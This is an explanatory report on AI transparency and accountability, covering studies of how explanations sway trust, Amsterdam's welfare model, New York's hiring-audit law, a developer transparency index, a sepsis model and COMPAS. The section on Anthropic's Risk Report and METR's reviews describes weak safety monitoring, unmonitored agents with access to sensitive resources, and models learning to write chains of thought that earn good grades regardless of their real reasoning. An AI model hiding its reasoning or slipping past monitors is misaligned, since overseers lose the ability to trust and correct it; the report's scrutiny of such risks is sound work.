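People given empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than people given none, contrary to what the researchers expected. Earlier studies that Shymanski and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they increased trust only when they seemed to come from a human. A third found that they made human moderators of online comments seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

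Bad explanations can even make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. They gave some participants explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had made its prediction. Fewer people followed the AI in this group than in the group that received no explanation. Most people have opinions about pop songs, and the participants tended to go with their own intuition.

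### The halo around an explanation

A halo effect occurs when people's opinion of one quality affects their opinion of another, as when a well-dressed witness seems more honest. An explanation might create a halo effect if people judge a model's accuracy by how good the explanation seems.

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) use "XAI halo effect" (XAI is short for explainable AI) only for cases in which a bad explanation leads people to reject good advice. They call the opposite case, in which a plausible explanation leads people to accept bad advice, the white-box paradox. Correll and colleagues use "halo" for an effect in either direction.

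Cabitza and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. Thirteen of the answers were correct, but six of those came with irrelevant explanations. In one puzzle, students had to remove the word that did not belong. The chatbot correctly removed "flowers", but explained that the remaining words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

The students solved significantly fewer puzzles when a correct answer came with a bad explanation, although they were not significantly less confident. They could have checked the answers themselves, but often seem not to have done so. But the good and bad explanations came with different puzzles, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the puzzles were.

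In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) asked participants to use an image classifier and then estimate how often it was right. Participants significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they had seen how well it performed.

In both experiments, a halo effect lowered people's opinion of a system. The results make it plausible that a polished explanation could raise people's opinion of a poor system, but they do not establish this. If a good model uses patterns that seem strange to people, an accurate explanation could also make it less popular than a worse model with a more familiar explanation.

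### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models can produce a polished explanation for almost any answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such explanations affect people who cannot easily check the answer. They showed high-school graduates questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The participants were in five groups of 25.

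| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation arguing that the answer was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Explanation arguing for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports this more strongly for one-sided explanations. Chains of thought increased acceptance of right answers but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. Each percentage comes from roughly 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The results therefore suggest, but do not establish, that hearing both sides helps.

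Participants said that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full chain of thought. But a different model had written the one-sided explanation afterwards, so it could not have been a record of how the first model reached the answer. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they judged 86.7 per cent of the answers to be correct, and only 55.8 per cent of those judgments were right.

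People also tend to overestimate language models' accuracy when they see the models' ordinary explanations, according to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). The paper compared people's confidence in an answer with the model's confidence, and the model's confidence predicted much better whether the answer was right. The comparison does not show what people would have believed without an explanation.

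*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* compared AI predictions shown with and without explanations. Its 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a class or whether people earned above a certain income. Those who received a neutrally worded explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, but they were not more accurate. The most aggressively persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

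Experienced evaluators seem to respond to fluent explanations too. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some received an AI system's recommendations, and some received recommendations with written explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators more likely to comply but did not improve their decisions, partly because they more often followed mistaken advice to reject a proposal.

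"Mistaken" here means that an expert panel disagreed with the advice, and the panel could have been wrong about some early-stage ideas. An earlier abstract of the same experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that explanations made evaluators follow the AI's advice 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones. A fluent argument may have more influence when evaluators have no facts to check it against.

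### Whether people see AI as more neutral than humans

People may assume an AI system is neutral before anyone discloses anything about it. Chao and Choi (2026) describe six experiments in which more than 2,500 people imagined a dispute at work that affected a bonus or promotion, and learned that either a manager or an AI system had decided for or against them.

When the decision was in their favour, people thought it was fair whether a person or AI had made it. When it went against them, they thought it was fairer if it came from AI than from a person, and they were more willing to accept it. Chao and Choi attribute this to a belief that AI is less emotional and therefore more impartial. When they reminded participants that algorithms often copy human bias, the difference disappeared.

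The disputes were imaginary, and someone who really lost a promotion might react differently. The results still suggest a problem for accountability, because fewer people will appeal against an unfair decision if the decision-maker seems impartial. The reminder, also a simple form of transparency, made people more critical. It described a general weakness of such systems rather than the details of one model.

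Other research has found the opposite preference. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2018 experiment in which people considered algorithms less fair than humans at hiring and evaluating workers. They thought that algorithms lacked intuition and that it was dehumanising to have a machine evaluate them. They judged algorithms and humans about equally fair at more mechanical tasks, such as scheduling.

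Part of the disagreement may come from what people have in mind when they answer. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI in public-sector hiring, and randomized the order of the questions. People who thought about human recruiters first were less worried about AI, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. The university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who thought about AI first became more worried about human recruiters.

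The order of two questions cannot change how fair a hiring system is. Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI could therefore emphasise human bias instead of showing that a particular system is fair. A true statement about biased recruiters would have much the same effect as the true but irrelevant facts in the bar exam study.

### When disclosure lowers trust or exposes unfairness

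Transparency does not always make a model seem better. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers that were right about 97, 76 and 3 per cent of the time. Explanations did not increase people's reported trust in any of them, and reduced it for the most accurate one. Participants could probably see that the worst classifier was nearly always wrong. The bar exam model, by contrast, was right about most candidates, and its mistakes were much harder to notice.

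Organisations can choose explanations that hide a model's bias, which researchers call fairwashing, or ones that help people deal with it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led people to make fairer decisions about parole. The 48 participants agreed with the AI 56.6 per cent of the time with these explanations and 58.9 per cent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement therefore does not seem to have come from participants distrusting the AI more in general.

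Relevant information can only help people who look at it, and some people choose not to. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000. An AI system flagged some borrowers as riskier than others, and participants could see an explanation, which might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. Many chose not to see it, especially when their bonus depended on whether the loans were repaid.

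## What disclosure has achieved in systems and companies under scrutiny

Outside the laboratory, disclosures also reach journalists, auditors and regulators, whose job is to examine them. Examples so far include a city's attempt to build a fair welfare model, a law on hiring software, a yearly scorecard of AI developers, and one developer's published claims about its own safety.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

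In 2021 Amsterdam began an experiment with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications needed further investigation. Rotterdam had already used a similar model, with bad results. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes the Rotterdam model's risk scores, which the newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed. The model discriminated against people who spoke little Dutch, and seeming shy to a social worker could count against someone. People could not find out whether it had flagged them, or why.

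Amsterdam worked much more openly. It consulted the Participatieraad, a citizens' council on work and income, about the design and use of its Smart Check model, and asked Hans de Zwart, a researcher at a local university, for an expert opinion. It also described Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that government bodies use. According to the entry, the model had learned from historical data and used 15 data points, and an employee would check the applications it picked out. The city promised to decide after a pilot whether this approach was better for Amsterdam's citizens.

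The model itself was fairly easy to read. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, it was an "explainable boosting machine" with 15 non-sensitive inputs. In its basic form, such a model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Anyone can plot a curve such as f₁ and read off how many points each value of its input adds to an applicant's risk score.

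Early tests showed that the model was unfair to migrants and men. In response, the team reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others, and tried the new version on real applications from April 2023. That version was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned the system.

Accounts of the pilot differ. The project page on Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and flagged fewer applications without good reason. It calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data from the pilot through a public records request. In their 2025 article, they describe the system as still neither fair nor effective.

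Both accounts of bias could be right. Suppose the pilot included 100 women and 100 men whose applications were in order, and the model flagged 30 of the women and 20 of the men. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22. A reporter could truthfully write that the model had wrongly flagged more women, even though an official could also be right to call the result inconclusive. The accounts of effectiveness are harder to reconcile, though the two sides may have compared the model with different things.

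Outcome testing seems to have done more than openness to expose the problem. The 15 curves could not have revealed a bias against women, because sex was not one of the inputs. Suppose a recent change of address adds points, and 30 per cent of honest female applicants have recently moved, compared with 20 per cent of honest male ones. The curve shows how many points a move adds, but not that women are more likely to have moved. To find the bias, someone has to run the model on real applicants and count the results by sex.

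The order of events also supports this. The city completed its evaluation at the end of 2023, more than a year before the journalists published theirs, so their analysis cannot have caused the decision. The consultations came earlier, but the city went ahead with the pilot after them.

Openness probably still helped. A city that has publicly promised to judge a pilot by its results will find it harder to continue quietly after bad results. The records release also let people outside Amsterdam learn from the failure. Without it, they would have had only the project page's account of fewer false positives and an inconclusive bias analysis.

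### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some disclosure, whereas Amsterdam's was voluntary. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithmic system. An employer must have had such an audit within the past year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the software.

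The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

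Such a table shows an applicant how the tool has treated people, which a formula would not. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.50 has met its duty to disclose. The ratios also don't measure whether the tool finds good workers. A tool that chose applicants at random would be useless for that, yet its ratios would be close to 1. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

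In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues checked how many employers had complied. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. Only 18 (4.6 per cent) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to applicants.

Anywhere from none to all of the other 373 could have been breaking the law. Some may not use such software. Others may use it in a way the law does not cover, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist" or replace a human decision. Software that only stores CVs doesn't count, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city's rules narrow the scope further. A score counts only if it is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

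Two employers might buy the same tool and use it differently. One rejects everyone who scores below 60, while the other tells its recruiters to give the score and the CV equal weight. Only the first needs an audit, but their websites may look identical. Each employer first decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how much weight recruiters actually give the score. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because a missing audit proves neither compliance nor a violation.

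A regulator can ask questions that a website visitor cannot. But New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's December 2025 review of the city's enforcement found poor results. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the responsible city department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17. These are potential violations, so the figures are better evidence that the department missed warning signs than of how many employers broke the law.

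DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. The department had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. It could not rely on complaints to identify these employers, because applicants often do not know that software has screened them. An employer that discloses nothing is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that posts an unflattering audit.

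Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations from the Comptroller's review. Public auditors with a right to inspect the department's work, not readers of the published summaries, obtained that promise.

### Scoring what AI developers publish

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have tried to compare the openness of companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives each company a point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. One indicator in the original list was whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour.

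| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers searched public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled six |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that the index changed what companies publish. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) attributes much of the rise to the index's process, in which developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

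The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time, partly to make sure that the information disclosed was useful. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Leaving these out raises the mean from 41 for all thirteen companies to about 50 for the other nine, which removes slightly more than half of the 17-point drop. Five companies from 2024 were also missing in 2025, which affects the comparison too.

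The differences between companies are more informative than the average, since all of them were scored on the new indicators. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and Writer improved significantly. Mistral had prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may account for some of its loss. Among all the companies the researchers contacted, the share that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

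In every edition, training data has been one of the areas companies are most secretive about. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored nothing for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

IBM's score of 95 means that it publishes a great deal. The score doesn't measure whether its models are accurate or fair, so a company could score highly by honestly documenting a terrible model. In Heald's terms, a point for publishing something rewards nominal rather than effective transparency unless somebody can use the information, which is presumably why the researchers made the indicators stricter.

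### What open weights reveal

Alibaba and DeepSeek were the newcomers that scored 26 and 32, even though both let anyone download their models' weights. Companies often call such models "open", but Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that the word, borrowed from open-source software, often doesn't fit. They examine five things that go into an AI system: the model, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. A company can release the model and keep control of most of the rest.

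Widder and colleagues grant that the most open systems allow some forms of oversight and experiment, and much of the research on explanations confirms this. Heap and colleagues could scramble the weights of the Pythia models, and Yavuz could test thousands of subsets of neurons in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, because the weights were public. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic could repeat its experiment on rhymes in full. Testers who have the weights can also run a model as often as they need without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot withdraw or alter copies already downloaded.

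Weights reveal much less about where a model's behaviour came from. Nobody could tell from the lender's nine numbers whether its records contained a few unlucky defaulters with two bank accounts, and billions of weights have the same limitation.

A model can look more accurate than it is if its training data included questions from the test. Suppose a model memorised the answers to half of the questions in a public test because they were in its training data. If it scores 90 per cent overall, it answered only 80 per cent of the new questions correctly, because (100 + 80) / 2 = 90. Someone with the training data could search it for the test questions, but someone with only the weights would have to write new questions or look for indirect signs of memorisation.

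Published weights also do not describe the whole service. A company may add hidden instructions, filters and search tools, or run a different version from the one it released. Someone using the model on the company's website cannot tell from the weights what those additions do.

Size is another obstacle. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Storing them would take at least nine expensive processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman consider necessary must therefore be fairly well funded or rent the equipment.

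Pythia's developers released its training data and many saved versions from different stages of training, as well as the finished model, so researchers can see when an ability appeared. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse (2024) compared more than 40 language models on 14 dimensions of openness, from training data to licences, and found that many were "open weight at best". In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers of open-weight models outscored the others on average. But IBM's score of 95 out of 100 raised that average considerably, and three other open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half.

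### Anthropic's safety claims and METR's reviews

Developers also publish conclusions about their own models that most readers cannot check. In August 2026 Anthropic released a long *Risk Report* (2026), part of which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment here means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. The argument consisted of eight claims. Some were about the models' abilities, including a claim that they were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others were about how likely it was that serious misalignment had gone unnoticed, and whether Anthropic's safeguards would limit the harm.

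The evaluator METR read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

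METR did not conclude that the models were misaligned, but its reasons change what a "low" risk implies about future models. A reader who credits the safeguards will expect the risk to stay low as models improve. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot do enough damage, every improvement weakens the argument that it is low.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring result is worth little if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose an assessment concludes "low risk" for 95 per cent of safe models and 80 per cent of dangerous ones. Someone who began with even odds and then read that conclusion should put the chance that the model is safe at

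0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54 per cent

An assessment that passed only 5 per cent of dangerous models would justify 95 per cent confidence. The published words could be the same in both cases.

An earlier review had a similar result. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

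Small samples leave a lot of room for error. If all 15 people in a random sample say no, as many as 18 per cent of their colleagues could still say yes, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Counting a sixteenth person's silence as a no would make the result look slightly stronger without adding any evidence. The outside review led Anthropic to plan a correction to the public report.

METR later received much more information, including a private version of the August report, to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had written publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate. Its central estimate was just below 2, which matched the public statement. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than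 too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, a doubt the public statement left out. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought that the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

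The public therefore had to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR does not sell the models, but outside scientists still could not form their own view. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders could then also judge the evaluators' work. Cotra, who works with METR, accepts that commercial secrets will prevent complete openness. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) likewise warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure.

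Anthropic published some information that was against its own interest. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an incident in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and the company's admission that training had exposed models' chains of thought to grading pressure. A model under this pressure may learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Such admissions are more credible than reassurances because a company has little reason to invent them. Outside researchers can also use them to decide what to investigate next.

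### Why visible failures are a biased sample

People know about Smart Check's faults largely because Amsterdam released the records. A city that built a worse model in secret might never have appeared in the news. Suppose 30 of 100 open systems and 30 of 100 secret ones are seriously unfair, and outsiders discover 20 of the unfair open systems but only 3 of the unfair secret ones. Open and secret systems are equally likely to be unfair in this example, but a reader who counts scandals will think that open systems are almost seven times as likely to be unfair.

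Such a count might also discourage organisations from being open. Amsterdam took more care than Rotterdam, yet its failure became the subject of an international article. The reporters had a good reason to choose the case, since earlier stories had covered badly designed systems and they wanted to know whether a careful attempt could succeed. But one case cannot show how often careful attempts fail.

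Selective publication can also make results look too good. An employer whose audit shows equal treatment has more reason to post it than one whose audit shows a ratio of 0.50, so the 18 audits the students found may not be typical. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But when companies can veto reviews, readers cannot know how many critical ones were never published.

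Disclosure may also prevent harm without leaving a trace. An employer might drop a biased tool because an audit was due, leaving no audit to post and no scandal to report. *Null Compliance* would have counted that employer among the 373 without an audit.

These cases also do not show what would have happened without disclosure. Amsterdam might have stopped after a confidential pilot with the same results, and Meta might have published less in 2025 with or without an index. A fairer comparison would test systems picked at random from a complete list, whether or not anyone had complained about them. New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and a city spokesperson said that the March 2026 list contained a record number. But Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to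 declare their own tools, so the record may reflect more tools or just more complete reporting.

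## Accountability that does not depend on an explanation

Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check because of its results, without first finding out why the retrained model had turned against women. Accountability involves four questions that people often run together:

1. What does the system do, and whom does it get wrong?
2. Why does it do that?
3. Who must answer for its effects?
4. What remedy follows?

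Testing can show what a system does even when no engineer can say why. A law can decide in advance who is responsible, for instance by holding a lender accountable for every refusal it issues, whatever software it uses. A court can award compensation, and a lender can reconsider an application or withdraw a model, without knowing what caused a mistake. But an engineer who wants to repair the model needs at least a rough idea of what went wrong, and an applicant who wants to do better next time needs to know what would change the result.

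Several people may have to answer for the same mistake. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight in medicine. A doctor who follows bad advice from software, a hospital that bought the software without testing it, the company that sold it and a regulator that ignored complaints would each have failed in a different way. None of them could excuse the failure by saying that the software is hard to interpret.

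### A sepsis model and its vendor's figures

An outcome test compares a system's outputs with what happened. Researchers at the University of Michigan ran one on the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for more than half of US hospitals, sold the model without publishing its full workings.

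The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh and colleagues found an AUC of 63 per cent in nearly 40,000 hospital stays.

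Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model sent alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the cases. About 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic and Singh's team had measured different things, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted.

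A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients showed how much the timing matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives these results:

| Predictions included in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

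Doctors order a blood culture when they already suspect an infection, so the researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs of the doctors' suspicion. If so, it would look accurate but be useless as an early warning. By changing which predictions they counted, the researchers learned something about why the model worked, as well as what it did, without examining its internal workings.

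Epic disputed the first Michigan study, arguing that a higher alert threshold would suit clinicians better (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases. It would not change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and this time an outside test largely supported the company's figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 82 to 92 per cent, where Epic had reported 83 to 86 per cent. The old version's AUC in the same hospitals was 65 to 84 per cent. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new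 version's AUC was still 80 to 90 per cent.

The old version was a type of regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The new one combines many decision trees and is harder to follow. It is also trained on each hospital's own records and uses a better definition of sepsis, so the comparison does not prove that complexity helped. Still, the comparison shows that a hospital can find out which of two models is better without understanding either.

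A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when the condition is rare. At the Michigan site, 41 of every 1,000 patients in the test had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of them, the model would flag about 25 of the 41, along with 17 per cent of the other 959, which is 163 people. Only 25 of the 188 alerts, or 13 per cent, would be right, although the AUC at this site was 82 per cent.

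The hospitals also needed different thresholds to catch 60 per cent of cases, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients, which is a more useful safeguard than one national accuracy figure.

### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

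COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions but kept the exact calculation secret, so the news organisation ProPublica tested the outputs. It obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with the defendants' later arrests.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 1 to 4 as low and all others as higher risk. These were the results over two years:

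| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not arrested again, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Arrested again, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Arrested again, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among Black defendants who were not arrested again, 805 of 1,795 had received a higher score from COMPAS, a false positive rate of 44.9 per cent. For white defendants, the rate was 23.5 per cent (349 of 1,488). The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants: 47.7 per cent of those who were arrested again had received a low score, compared with 28.0 per cent of Black defendants who were arrested again.

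Northpointe replied that a higher score meant nearly the same thing for both groups. In ProPublica's own table, 63 per cent of Black defendants with higher scores were arrested again (1,369 of 2,174), as were 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores (505 of 854). Statisticians call this predictive parity. Anthony Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS by a closely related standard, calibration, which requires each score to correspond to the same chance of rearrest in both groups.

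*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, because they had measured different things. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a tool that satisfies one standard will usually fail the other. Let p be the share of a group that is arrested again, PPV the share of higher scores that prove correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

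FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the whole group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who are not arrested again, gives the false positive rate.

In ProPublica's data, p was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If a tool had a PPV of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent for both groups, the equation would give a false positive rate of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 28 per cent for white defendants. If a designer instead set the false positive rate at 34 per cent and the false negative rate at 35 per cent for both groups, a higher score would be correct for 67 per cent of the Black defendants who received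 one but only 55 per cent of the white defendants. A judge would then have a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on race.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Calibrated scores can have the same average across groups for people who behave alike only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. Even meeting both standards approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgment, so publishing the COMPAS formula would not have resolved the dispute.

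The conflict depends on treating base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates if people change their behaviour in response to it. This may matter when people know the rule and can plan around it, but defendants scored by a secret formula have little chance to do so.

Which standard matters more depends on what happens to people with higher scores. If a judge adds ten months to their sentences, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again serve on average about 2.1 months more than white defendants who also would not have been arrested again (10 × (0.449 − 0.235)). If a higher score only leads to an offer of drug treatment or job training, a false positive does less harm. An outcome test can provide these numbers, but someone still has to decide which inequality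 is acceptable and defend that decision in public.

ProPublica published its data, which allowed other people to find an error in it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing mistake had inflated the overall rate of rearrest from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake also affected the positive predictive value, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its main finding.

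### What outcome tests miss

An outcome test is flawed if its definition of the outcome is flawed. COMPAS predicts arrests, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's objection that this ignores false arrests and crimes that lead to no arrest.

A better definition of recidivism takes work to apply. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009, and it counts people as recidivists only if they enter prison again to serve a new sentence. To apply that definition, Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, had to turn a complicated set of legal rules into a program. For example, the program had to exclude people who return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence. The researchers corrected the program until its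 labels matched those of legal experts, then applied it to 17,542 releases.

Their study also illustrates why test results may not establish one person's risk: many models can be about equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular inmate. Singh and Castillo found less disagreement than the mathematical worst case would allow, but when models do disagree, the prison cannot tell from their overall accuracy which one is right. They propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This resolves the disagreement in the inmate's favour without anyone having to explain it, though it could also lead the prison to underestimate the risk posed by some people who will reoffend.

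Equal results do not guarantee that a model treats people alike. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research on COMPAS data in which models often passed tests of fair outcomes but reached their decisions unfairly. An organisation that cares about the grounds for a decision as well as the overall results would have to check for this kind of unfairness separately.

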